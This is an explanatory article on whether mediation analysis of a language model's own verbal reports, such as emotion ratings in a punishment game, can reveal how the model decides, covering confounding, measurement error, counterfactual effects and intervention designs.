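# Can mediation analysis on a language model's own verbal reports reveal how it decides?

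## Mediators, verbal reports and decision mechanisms

Mediation analysis is a group of statistical methods that split the effect of one variable on another into the part that runs through a third variable and the part that does not. Psychologists and medical researchers have long used it on people, and some researchers now apply it to large language models. Their third variable is something the model wrote about itself, such as a rating of its emotions or a statement of how confident it is. If they find an effect that runs through this variable, they conclude that the emotion or confidence helped produce the model's decision.

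Suppose a prompt tells a model that two players earned 30 points together, and that the player who divided the points kept 20 and gave the other 10. The prompt asks the model to rate its anger, then to either accept the split or pay a few points to wipe out the divider's earnings. Over many rounds, the model reports more anger when the split is more lopsided, and it punishes the divider more often when it reports more anger. The natural reading is that unfairness caused anger and anger caused the punishment.

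In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this game and drew that conclusion. Four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) played the observer for 60 rounds at a time, with splits from 15:15 to 20:10 and a price of punishment between 0 and 9 points out of 10. Instead of an anger score, the researchers asked the models to rate valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is) from −100 to +100, both after the split and again after the choice.

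The claim that anger increases punishment comes from research on people. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2023) cites both correlational studies in which anger mediates punishment and experiments in which researchers made people angry and saw them punish more. A mediation analysis of a model's ratings provides only correlational evidence, unless someone also finds a way to change the supposed anger directly.

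The *treatment* is the condition the experimenter varies, here the split, and the *outcome* is the decision. The *mediator* is the intermediate variable that supposedly carries the treatment's effect to the outcome. The *total effect* is the average change in the outcome when the treatment changes, by whatever route. In the game, it is the difference in punishment rate between unfair and fair splits. *Causal mediation analysis* (Fernainy, Godard-Sebillotte and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the terms with invented figures about diabetes, in which having a regular doctor lowers the risk of complications by 14.4 percent. The *indirect effect* is the 8.1 points of that reduction that occur because patients with a regular doctor get urgent appointments sooner. The *direct effect* is the other 6.3 points, which cover every other route.

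A researcher can look up the waiting time for an appointment but can't look up a language model's anger, so the analysis relies on a *verbal report* instead. Here, a verbal report is anything a model outputs about its own state or reasons, including a rating, a stated belief, an explanation, or the reasoning it writes before an answer. The proposed explanation, however, is about an *internal state*, a pattern in the numbers the network computes that may influence the report, the decision, or both.

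### Describing the mechanism and being part of it

Whether a verbal report describes the mechanism behind a decision and whether it is part of that mechanism are separate questions, though they are easily confused. A thermometer reading describes a fever but plays no part in causing it. A wrong temperature on a hospital chart can still change what the doctor prescribes. Similarly, a model might write "anger: 80" when no anger-like state was at work anywhere in the network, and that text might then make the next output more likely to be "punish".

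Three causal structures can all make ratings and decisions move together:

- *Readout*: an internal state drives the decision, and the report reads that state.
- *Common input*: the network computes report and decision separately from the same prompt. The words "kept 20 and handed over 10" are enough to produce an angry number, because people write angrily about such things, and enough to produce a punishment too.
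- *Report as cause*: the text of the report influences the decision.

Common input should be suspected more often than it usually is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined tasks in which a model reports on its own activations and found that features of the input alone often predict the right answer. In a test where those features no longer predicted the answers, performance fell to near chance. A model can therefore give an accurate report without reading any of its internal states.

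Several authors have tried to spell out what a genuine readout would require. For Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, a self-report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also asks for accuracy, and for grounding, which means that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey's internality criterion adds that the influence must not run through text the model has already produced, since a model can infer a good deal about itself by reading its own output. (A further criterion, that the network must represent the fact of being in the state, is one Lindsey does not test directly.)

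A report could meet all of these conditions and still describe a state that had no influence on whether the model punished, because none of the conditions concerns the decision. For mediation, a report is *faithful* only if it matches the factors or the computation that produced the decision.

### How a model gets from prompt to decision

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and processes it through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this process in terms of the *residual stream*. Every token position has one running vector, and each component reads that vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. Li, Xiong and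 colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that all the layers share. Components called attention heads also fetch information from the vectors at earlier positions, but no component can use those at later positions.

At the last position, the network turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A separate step then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one according to the probabilities (sampling). In sampling, a temperature setting controls how random the draw is. This step adds the chosen token to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

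"The decision" can therefore mean a probability or a single pick. If the network gives "punish" a probability of 0.8, greedy decoding selects it every time, while sampling at temperature 1 selects it in about four runs out of five. Liu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and repeated the game at temperature 0 as a check. A verbal report can also be treated as a set of probabilities or a single pick. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked models to rate their state from 0 to 9 and took the probability-weighted average of all ten digits instead of sampling one.

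In this design, the activations at any position depend only on the text up to that position, so the same text gives the same activations. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, rely on this when they paste a model's earlier answer back into a new prompt and treat the internal state just after it as the original one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only as generated text. Written text can thus serve as the model's working memory, which is why a report might be part of the decision mechanism.

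### Before, apart or after

When and where the researcher asks for the report settles much of what the data could possibly show.

When a model gives a report before its decision in the same context, as in the punishment game, its rating is already in the prompt when it chooses. All three causal structures are then possible, separately or mixed. Sampling offers a way to isolate one of them. Suppose −80 and −60 are equally probable valence ratings and one is drawn at random. The activations before the draw are identical, so if the −80 runs end in punishment more often, the written number caused this rather than a hidden difference in anger.

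Asking a model for a report can also change its behaviour, whatever the answer, an effect called *reactivity*. Liu and colleagues found that their models punished more when the prompt asked for emotion ratings than when it did not. Martorell and Bianchi found a similar effect inside the network. They trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity such as wellbeing or interest from the activations, on eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probe's score at the start of a reply to a rating question differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its score at the start of an ordinary next reply. A question about the length of the previous response shifted the score just as much. Where ratings and probe scores were significantly related, scores taken after the question explained 13.6 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.0 percent for scores taken before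 it.

Later text cannot alter the activations from before the question, and in principle the model could still attend to them. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does, which weakens the case that the rating measures the state the unfair split produced.

Reactivity is not universal, though. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts with and without a request for a confidence level on eight tasks. Accuracy stayed the same, and the output probabilities shifted modestly, and only in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Researchers need a no-report condition, which is easy to run, to tell whether asking for a report affects the model's decisions.

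If the rating comes from a separate call, in which the model sees the same split and only has to rate it, the rating cannot have caused the decision, because it never appears in the call that produces the decision. It can only serve as a proxy for an internal state that both calls might share. For example, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, collect a model's stated confidence in a separate pass and then test whether it predicts which questions the model declines when the prompt allows it to abstain. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask for probabilities and actions in separate contexts to avoid reactivity, an effect found in experiments on people, in which stating a belief can influence what they do next.

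A drawback of separating the two calls, as Yamin and colleagues concede, is that a stated belief may have no connection to anything else the model outputs. If both prompts open with the same description of the split, the activations over that description are identical, so a shared state is at least possible. The activations diverge once the instructions differ. If the instructions come first, the activations differ from the start.

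A report that follows the decision may be an effect of it, because the choice is already in the text and the model can produce a rating that suits it. Liu and colleagues treat their second rating as a measure of how the choice changed the reported emotion. That rating could not be the mediator, because a mediator has to come before the outcome, as Fernainy and colleagues note. Explanations given after the fact can also sound convincing without being true. When Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times. They attribute this to imitation of how people talk about writing.

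A verbal report that comes late is not necessarily made up. Kumaran, Conmy and their co-authors found evidence that Gemma 3 27B forms an assessment of its answer right after giving it, before being asked for a confidence level, and retrieves that assessment when asked. But because the assessment forms after the answer, it cannot have produced the answer.

### What counts as a decision mechanism

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats a mechanism as a causal chain from a cause to an effect, with mediators as the nodes in between. This chain can be described in more or less detail. A coarse description lists only the input features that mattered. Researchers can delete a token from the prompt and measure how much the probability of "punish" changes, which might show that the split matters a lot and the price of punishment matters less. A more detailed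 description explains how the network used those features in its internal computation.

A coarse account of a decision can leave out what people most want to know. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, a model's refusal of a request might depend on a concept of toxicity or merely on the mention of certain demographic groups. Both could produce the same refusals on many prompts, but the toxicity concept is far more likely to work on new ones. The punishment game has the same ambiguity. An anger-like state could mediate the effect of the split on the choice, or the network could apply something close to a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment. Liu and colleagues describe their models' behaviour as threshold-like, with punishment rising sharply as soon as the split moves from 15:15 to 16:14.

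A middle level of explanation lies between listing the influential input features and describing how the network implements the decision. Kumaran, Daw and their co-authors propose that a model compares its confidence with a threshold and abstains when it falls short, and they explicitly make no claim about how the network implements this. Claims that an emotion or a belief mediates a decision usually belong at this level. They assert that some intermediate variable exists and causally affects the decision, which a list of influential input features can't establish.

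### Why researchers use verbal reports

The method requires only one extra question in the prompt and a regression afterwards. It also puts models and people on the same scale. Liu and colleagues compared their four models with 1,017 human players who had given the same ratings in the same game. The method also works on closed models, whose developers sell access to the output but keep the network private. Kumaran, Conmy and their co-authors note that most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, and access to activations is rarer still. Yamin and colleagues designed their tests to need only stated beliefs and actions.

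Researchers have less excuse for relying on verbal reports when a model's weights are public, as they are for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues list searching the hidden layers for emotion-related activations as future work.

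## What mediation statistics can and cannot identify

The punishment game produces a table that records the split, the rating and the choice for each round. A mediation analysis uses the table to estimate the share of the split's effect on punishment that supposedly ran through the rating. The calculation works on any three columns of numbers. Whether the result describes a cause depends on how the numbers were produced, which the table alone can't show.

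### Three regressions

Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, gave psychologists the standard recipe, and by 2010 their paper had more than 17,000 citations. Let X be the treatment, R the report and D the decision. In the game, X is 0 for a fair split and 1 for an unfair one, R is a rating of anger, and D is a score for how strongly the model leans towards punishing. The researcher fits three equations by least squares:

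- D = constant + *c*X + error
- R = constant + *a*X + error
- D = constant + *c′*X + *b*R + error

The coefficient *c* is the total effect, and *a* is the effect of the split on the rating. Path *b* is the average difference in D between runs that had the same split but gave ratings one point apart. The direct effect, *c′*, is what remains of the split's effect once the rating is in the equation. The indirect effect is *a* × *b*. With least squares, *c* always equals *c′* + *ab*, so the proportion mediated is *ab*/*c*. (In Baron and Kenny's own diagram, *c* stands for the direct path. The prime came later.)

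Baron and Kenny required *a*, *b* and *c* all to differ from zero, and the treatment's coefficient to shrink once the mediator enters the equation. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) showed in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that the requirement on *c* is unnecessary, because a direct effect can cancel an indirect effect in the opposite direction. Baron and Kenny recommended using a formula for the standard error of *ab* to judge whether it differs from zero, but many researchers now use a bootstrap interval. They draw rows from the table at random, with replacement, until they have a new table of the same size, then recompute *ab* from it. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. If the interval excludes zero, they report mediation.

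The regression estimates path *b* only by comparing runs that happened to have different ratings. That comparison does not establish that raising the rating by one point would raise D by *b*, although the word "path" suggests it would.

### One result from three mechanisms

Suppose a researcher randomises the split and finds *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and a total effect of 1. The indirect effect is 0.5, so the rating appears to mediate 50 percent of the effect. Readout, common input and report as cause can each produce these numbers.

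Let U stand for anything else in the prompt that makes a split look better or worse, such as its wording. Let e be noise that affects only the report, and let v be noise that affects only the decision. All three are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

In the readout case, an internal state S = X + U feeds both the report, R = S + e, and the decision, D = S + v. In the common input case, the equations are the same, but the network computes X + U separately for the report and for the decision, and the two copies share only the prompt. In the report as cause case, the report is still R = X + U + e, but the decision is D = 0.5R + 0.5X + w, where w is independent normal noise with variance 1.5.

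The regression coefficients follow from the variances and covariances. In readout, among runs with the same split, R has a variance of 2, half from U and half from e, and its covariance with D is 1, all from U. Path *b* is the covariance divided by the variance of R, so it is 0.5. In report as cause, the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so *b* is again 0.5. The variance of D is also the same in both cases, since 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2.

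| | Readout | Common input | Report as cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, total effect | 1, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.5, 1 |
| Proportion mediated, by regression | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Raise R by 1 by hand | D stays the same | D stays the same | D rises by 0.5 |
| Raise the state behind the report by 1 | R and D both rise by 1 | R rises by 1, D stays the same | The equations contain no S |
| Share of the effect that the report's text really carries | 0% | 0% | 50% |

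Because the noise is normal, the whole joint distribution of X, R and D is the same in all three cases. No cleverer statistic computed from these three columns could separate them, and neither could a larger sample. Only an intervention can. Setting the report by hand moves the decision only in report as cause. Changing S moves both outputs only in readout. (A real network would have some activations behind the report even in report as cause. Changing those would shift the decision too, but only by way of the text, and holding the text fixed would stop it.)

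The regression's estimate is also wrong in different ways. In readout, the state carries all of the effect and the text none, so the estimate of 50 percent is wrong for both. In common input, the state that the report is based on has no influence on the decision.

Geneticists face the same problem when they ask whether a DNA variant affects a trait through the activity of a nearby gene, because they measure all three quantities imperfectly. Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill (2023), in *The trouble with triples*, showed that with measurement error, quite different causal structures fit such data equally well. They simulated 100,000 datasets for each of three structures and ran a standard model-selection procedure. It picked the right structure about 62 percent of the time with 200 observations per dataset, and never more than 65 percent of the time with up to 5,000. When they added partial mediation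 as an option, which was false for every dataset, the procedure chose it in about 38 percent of cases with 200 observations and in up to 88 percent with 5,000.

Common input closely resembles a case in which the treatment affects the mediator and the outcome separately and the researcher measures the treatment with error. A label such as "unfair split" captures only part of what the network responds to, so two prompts with the same label can still differ in ways that make both the rating and the punishment harsher.

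### Noise in the report sets the proportion

The 50 percent in the readout case came entirely from the chosen amount of noise in the report. If *e* has variance *k* instead of 1, path *b* becomes 1/(1 + *k*), which is also the proportion mediated because *a* and the total effect are both 1. The result is 100 percent with no noise and 25 percent with a variance of 3, although the report has no effect on the decision in any of these cases.

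Two models could therefore decide in exactly the same way and have very different proportions mediated because one gives more erratic ratings. A researcher could also raise the proportion without changing how the model decides. If e came only from random sampling of the rating, averaging four separately sampled ratings would cut its variance to 0.25 and raise the proportion mediated from 50 to 80 percent. Taking the probability-weighted average of all the digits, as Martorell and Bianchi did, would remove that noise altogether.

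Baron and Kenny stated that their method assumes the mediator is measured without error, and warned that error usually makes the mediator look weaker and the direct effect stronger. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (2024) notes that this problem gets much less attention than confounding, though self-reports are a well-known source of measurement error. The standard correction for linear models, which *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2020) applies to medical data, divides the indirect effect by the measurement's reliability, which is the share of variance in the measured mediator that comes from the true one.

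In the readout example, half of the report's variance within each treatment group comes from S, so the corrected indirect effect is 0.5/0.5 = 1. This is correct for S, which carries the whole effect. But the same correction also gives 100 percent in the common-input example, where the state behind the report carries none of the effect, and in the report-as-cause example, where the true figure is 50 percent. In the report-as-cause example, the mediator is the text itself, which the researcher has recorded without error. A researcher can therefore conclude that noisy ratings understate the real mediation only if they already know that the report is a readout.

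### Effects defined by what would have happened

The regression recipe defines the indirect effect as a product of coefficients, so it is hard to say what the product estimates. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) defined the effect without relying on a regression. Let R(0) and R(1) be the reports a model would give under a fair and an unfair split, and let D(x, r) be the decision it would make with split x and report r. The total effect is the difference between D(1, R(1)) and D(0, R(0)), averaged over runs.

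The *natural direct effect* is the average of D(1, R(0)) − D(0, R(0)), where the split changes from fair to unfair but the report stays what it would have been under a fair split. The *natural indirect effect*, as defined in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), is the average of D(1, R(1)) − D(1, R(0)), where the split stays unfair and only the report changes. The two effects add up to the total effect.

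Both definitions contain D(1, R(0)), the decision a model would make if it faced an unfair split but gave the report it would have given for a fair one. Statisticians call this a cross-world quantity because it combines the treatment from one condition with the mediator from the other. Researchers can rarely observe it for a person because, as Pearl explains, they would have to test the same individual under both conditions.

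Pearl also distinguishes natural effects from the *controlled direct effect*, in which the researcher sets the mediator to one chosen value for everybody. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin without treatment, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. But if a doctor gives the patient aspirin in both conditions, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero.

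The proportion mediated for the same patient depends on how the indirect effect is defined. Pearl's definition holds the treatment at its untreated value and changes only the mediator, so it compares D(0, R(1)) with D(0, R(0)). Aspirin without the drug does nothing for this patient, so the indirect effect is zero. The textbook's definition holds the treatment on, and the aspirin then accounts for the entire recovery. A model that punishes only when the split is unfair *and* a high anger rating is already in its context would behave like the patient, and its proportion mediated would be 0 or 100 percent depending on the definition.

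The two conventions agree when the report has the same effect whether the treatment is on or off. When it doesn't, the regression needs a term for the product of X and R. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto show that the indirect effect is then *ab* with the treatment off and *a*(*b* + *k*) with it on, where *k* is the coefficient of the product term. Leaving the term out means assuming that these two indirect effects are equal.

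### Why randomising the treatment is not enough

To identify these natural effects from ordinary data, researchers usually assume *sequential ignorability*, which *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) explains for psychologists. The first part of the assumption is that, among units with the same background characteristics, the treatment is independent of how each unit would respond. The second is that, among units that also share the same treatment, the mediator is independent of how each would respond, as if someone had assigned it by lottery.

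Randomising the split guarantees the first part but doesn't help with the second, because nobody randomised the ratings. Among runs with an unfair split, those with a rating of 80 may differ from those with a rating of 40 in the wording of the prompt, the persona or an internal state, and any of these could also affect punishment. In the readout example, the runs differ in U. A higher report indicates a higher U, and U raises D regardless of the report.

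The resulting error also biases the treatment coefficient, which many researchers believe is safe because they randomised the treatment. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains why with two calculus students. A teacher randomly assigns weekly quizzes to Alexa's class but not to Siri's, and the quizzes make students study more. Knowing only this, we would expect Alexa to do better on the exam. But if both studied for 28 hours, Siri did so without quizzes, so she probably likes mathematics more, and we would expect her to do better. When the regression controls for hours of study, having had quizzes therefore becomes a sign of liking mathematics less. This lowers the estimated direct effect of the quizzes, and the analysis counts the difference as mediation. In a simulation by Simonsohn, a mediator that did nothing appeared to mediate 100 percent of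 the effect. The readout example with a noise-free report gives the same figure.

Adding control variables helps only if they predate the treatment. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto stress that their result fails if something the treatment changed affects both the mediator and the outcome, even if the researcher has measured it. This problem arises when a model reasons in writing before it gives its rating, because the split influences the reasoning, and the reasoning can influence both the rating and the decision. Adding a summary of the reasoning to the regression does not recover the natural effects without a further assumption.

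Without the second part of the assumption, researchers can only calculate a range of indirect effects compatible with the data. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, worked out this range for experiments that randomise only the treatment and have a yes-or-no mediator and outcome. The range always includes zero, so such an experiment can't show whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

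### The critics and two replies

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, argued that mediation analyses are likely to be biased when researchers have not manipulated the mediator. They welcomed experiments that do manipulate it, but warned that these have their own problems and that inference about mediators is much harder than psychologists tend to assume. In *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (2021), Bullock and Green observed that leading journals of social and personality psychology still published the conventional analysis in nearly every issue. Simonsohn points out that Kenny had discussed the confounding problem in a 1981 publication with Judd, but that the famous 1986 paper leaves it out.

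Imai and his co-authors agree that the second part of sequential ignorability is a strong assumption that no one can test directly. They ask instead how badly it would have to fail before the result disappeared. In *sensitivity analysis*, the researcher supposes that some omitted common cause gives the error terms of the R equation and the final D equation a correlation ρ, then recalculates the indirect effect for different values of ρ. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero.

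Imai, Keele and Tingley ran a sensitivity analysis on a trial with 1,801 unemployed people, which compared a workshop on job-search skills with a booklet. The workshop seemed to reduce depression slightly by raising people's confidence in their job search. This indirect effect was −0.016 on a scale from 1 to 5, with an interval from −0.03 to −0.002. The analysis tested how the estimate changed with ρ, the correlation between the error terms of the mediator and outcome models. When the model allowed the workshop and confidence to interact, the indirect effect fell to zero at a ρ of −0.165 for the workshop group and −0.245 for the booklet group. In another study they cite, the indirect effect did not reach zero until ρ was 0.48.

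Their formula puts the indirect effect in the three-mechanism example at zero when ρ = 0.5. In readout and common input, the true ρ is exactly 0.5, because U makes up half the variance of both error terms. The true effect of the report is therefore zero in both, even though the result looks robust next to the published values. The analysis shows how much confounding would explain a result away, but not how much there is. There is reason to expect a lot in language models, because the same prompt produces both the report and the decision.

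The other reply is to manipulate the mediator. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto show that two separate experiments, one on whether the treatment changes the mediator and one on whether the mediator changes the outcome, can give the wrong indirect effect when units differ. Suppose that in half of all scenarios an unfair split raises the rating by 3 and each extra point of rating lowers D by 1. In the other half, the split lowers the rating by 1 and each extra point raises D by 3. Both average effects are +1, so multiplying them gives an indirect effect of +1, even though the indirect effect is −3 in every scenario.

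They propose two better designs. In the *parallel design*, a random half of the sample goes through the ordinary experiment, and in the other half the researcher randomises both treatment and mediator. Subtracting the second half's direct effect from the first half's total effect gives the indirect effect, but only if treatment and mediator do not interact for any unit. Their example is the ultimatum game, which is close to the punishment game. One player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to change activity in a region of the prefrontal cortex in people deciding whether to reject. The pulses made less difference for fair offers than for unfair ones, so the no-interaction assumption looks false there.

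In the *crossover design*, each unit goes through the experiment twice. The researcher records the mediator the first time, then switches the treatment and holds the mediator at its recorded value the second time, which yields the cross-world quantity directly. This requires that the first round does not affect the second, and that units respond to an assigned mediator value as they would to one that arose naturally. Both assumptions are hard to believe when the units are people. It is also hard to see how a researcher would hold an emotion at a recorded value.

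### What is different about a language model

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto's theorem requires that, among units with the same treatment and the same controls, every value of the mediator has some chance of occurring. Greedy decoding violates this condition because the prompt fully determines the report, so for any given prompt one report has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. A thousand greedy runs split evenly between one fair and one unfair prompt produce only two distinct rows of data, each copied 500 times. The report R then changes only when the treatment X does, so *b* is undefined.

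Researchers get around this by varying the items or giving the model different personas. This makes the ratings vary, but not at random. A short-tempered persona, for example, will probably lead to both angrier ratings and more punishment. Controlling for everything in the prompt would leave no variation in the rating, and anything left uncontrolled can confound the result. One compromise is to subtract each item's results in the fair run from its results in the unfair run, then check whether items with larger changes in rating also have larger changes in punishment. This removes fixed differences between items, but if the change of split is more vivid in some items, it could still produce larger changes in both rating and punishment for those items.

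When the model samples its rating at random, as with the −80 and −60 ratings earlier, sampling provides the random assignment that sequential ignorability requires, but only among runs that share all the text before the rating. Suppose that in the three-mechanism example the prompt fixes U, and e comes only from sampling. Within a single prompt, the slope of D on R is then 0 in readout and common input, and 0.5 in report as cause. If we pool runs from different prompts, U varies again and the misleading slope of 0.5 returns. If the model reasons in writing before the rating, the runs we compare must share that reasoning too. The method also covers only ratings that the model gives reasonably often.

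Language models are easy to run many times, so studies of models can have far more data than studies of people. In the readout example, 200 runs would give a 95 percent interval for the indirect effect of roughly 0.27 to 0.73, and 20,000 runs would give about 0.48 to 0.52. The true effect of the report is zero in both cases, so the larger sample only narrows the interval around a wrong estimate. Intervals can also be too narrow when the same items are run repeatedly. If the conclusion is supposed to hold for new items, a hundred runs on each of 50 items are not 5,000 independent observations, and the bootstrap should resample items.

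The choice to punish or accept is binary, and researchers usually analyse binary outcomes with logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds. Imai, Keele and Tingley warn that the product of coefficients does not carry over to logistic regression in any simple way. An invented example shows the problem. Half of all runs contain a low rating and half a high one, whether the split is fair or unfair. With a low rating, the model punishes 10 percent of fair splits and 50 percent of unfair ones. With a high rating, those figures are 50 and 90 percent.

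Within each rating group, the unfair split multiplies the odds of punishment by 9, which is a logit coefficient of 2.20. If the rating is ignored, the split raises punishment from 30 to 70 percent, and the coefficient is 1.69. A researcher who takes *c* − *c′* as the indirect effect would therefore report about −0.5, even though the split doesn't affect the rating here and *a* and *ab* are both zero. The problem disappears on the probability scale, where the difference is 40 percentage points with or without the rating. Imai, Keele and Tingley recommend working on that scale by using the fitted models to simulate the counterfactual decisions and averaging the results. When a model's token probabilities are available, the researcher can also use the probability of "punish" as the outcome.

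*Setting the report.* The biggest advantage is that an experimenter can run the same model on the same input again and choose the mediator. The crossover design, which asks so much of human subjects, takes four runs per item:

1. The fair split, with the model's own rating.
2. The unfair split, with the model's own rating.
3. The unfair split, with the rating from run 1 pasted in.
4. The fair split, with the rating from run 2 pasted in.

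The third run gives D(1, R(0)), which nobody can observe in a person. In the three-mechanism example, average D is 0 in the first run and 1 in the second under all three mechanisms. In the third run it is 1 for readout and common input, but 0.5 for report as cause. The second run's average minus the third's is the textbook's natural indirect effect, and the fourth's minus the first's is Pearl's, so the researcher can also check whether the two differ.

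The assumptions behind the design are much easier to accept here. A new context contains nothing from earlier runs, so there is no carry-over. If the pasted rating has the same tokens in the same place as one the model generated, the activations that follow are also the same. But if a developer's interface doesn't let the researcher write into the model's turn, the rating has to go into the user's message, which makes it a different prompt. The model might also almost never produce a mild rating after a grossly unfair split, so part of that rating's effect could come from the mismatch.

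Researchers apply the same idea to a longer text when they edit a model's written reasoning and observe its answer. Both experiments measure only the effect of the text. In the readout case, the four runs would correctly give an indirect effect of zero through the rating, even though the state behind the rating carries the whole effect of the split. Detecting the state's role requires changing the state itself. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2024) describes how researchers do this by copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, which makes a part of the network the mediator in Pearl's formulas.

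## Mediation studies that use models' ratings of themselves

Few researchers have run a formal mediation analysis with a model's own rating as the mediator. Apart from work on confidence and abstention, the main example is Liu and colleagues' study of a punishment game. Other researchers have tested parts of the chain from context to rating to decision. Some changed the emotional context and measured decisions, others changed it and measured ratings, and one team checked whether ratings still predict behaviour when the two come from separate conversations.

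### The punishment game in detail

The 1,017 people who played the main game also filled in questionnaires on their sensitivity to injustice, emotional reactivity, social preferences, depression and autistic traits. Liu and colleagues turned each person's age, gender and scores into a persona prompt and gave it to all four models, creating 4,068 model agents. Another 142 people took part in a follow-up. An earlier study of 100 agents by some of the same researchers had found only that ratings and punishment were correlated.

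The models rated unfair splits 19 to 48 points lower on valence than people did, and all four punished more often. GPT-3.5 also rated *fair* splits 46 points lower than people did.

| | Correlation of valence with punishment | Effect of the split through valence | Odds of punishing if asked for ratings, relative to not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | −0.028 | 2.0 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | −0.078 | 2.1 |
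| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | −0.018 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | −0.005 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | −0.003 | 170 |

(The last column belongs to the follow-up experiment and comes from adding up the published regression coefficients.)

The correlations cover only unfair splits and hold the price constant, but not the persona. An agent's persona could therefore explain both its ratings and its choices. Liu and colleagues got similar results from the two DeepSeek models at temperature 0, but this doesn't rule out that explanation.

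In the mediation analysis, the researchers let the price of punishment alter both the path from valence to punishment and the direct effect of the split. The mediated effects are negative because the researchers coded unfairness as the number of points the second player received, and more points meant a more pleasant rating and less punishment. All five effects differ significantly from zero, but with 61,020 decisions per group, even small effects would be significant. GPT-3.5's effect is significant too, although it punished more when punishment cost more, and its valence ratings did not improve after punishing as those of every other group did.

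Only o3-mini has a larger mediated effect than people do. DeepSeek-R1 has a smaller mediated effect than people, although its correlation is three times as strong as theirs, so the correlation is a poor guide to how much of the split's effect the rating mediates.

The threshold in the models' behaviour creates another problem. Suppose a network punishes any unequal split, and an unequal split separately changes its valence rating from +40 to −60, but the rating has no effect on the choice. If a regression treats the split as a number from 10 to 15, a straight line can't reproduce the jump in punishment between 15 and 14. The rating jumps at the same point, so the regression attributes the split's whole effect to the rating and wrongly shows full mediation. Entering each split as a separate category would fix this. Liu and colleagues did so in one analysis of punishment rates, but their mediation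 analysis appears to use the number of points.

As the price of punishing rose from low to high, the mediated effect shrank in people, from −0.036 to −0.020. It grew in the two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In o3-mini it went from −0.039 to −0.117, and in DeepSeek-R1 from −0.006 to −0.029. Liu and colleagues conclude that cost restrains the influence of emotion in people but not in these models. A ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. If a model punishes nearly every unfair split when punishment is cheap, its choices hardly vary, and no rating can predict them well. A higher price makes the choices vary more, so a rating can predict more of the variation. People punish less to begin with, so a high price could bring them close to never punishing, which would make their choices vary less.

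Liu and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict each choice from the unfairness, the price and the two ratings, and used SHAP values to divide the credit for its predictions among those inputs. Valence received 43 percent of the credit for o3-mini and 41 percent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 21 percent for people. The researchers infer that reasoning models put emotion ahead of fairness and cost. But SHAP values describe how the *classifier* made its predictions. A rating that sums up the split and the persona in one number would predict the choice very well even if it played no part in how the language model chose.

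### What asking for a rating changed

In the follow-up, the model agents also played the game with no mention of emotion. They punished more when they had to rate their feelings, and Liu and colleagues describe this as the first causal evidence that models turn emotion into moral action.

The comparison shows only that asking for a rating affects the agents' choices. Agents who were asked had an instruction about emotional reactions and their own ratings in their context when they chose. Either could make "punish" a more likely output, since people who describe their outrage in writing often go on to say that someone should be punished. A model that had merely learned this association from training text would also punish more when asked for a rating, so the manipulation doesn't rule out that explanation, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does.

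The experiment demonstrates reactivity, since asking agents about their emotions increased how much they punished. Even if the request did this by creating an anger-like state in the network, that state would explain only the additional punishment among agents who were asked. Agents who weren't asked also punished, and the comparison gives no information about why. To find out whether the supposed state drives those choices, someone would have to change it with no emotion question in the prompt.

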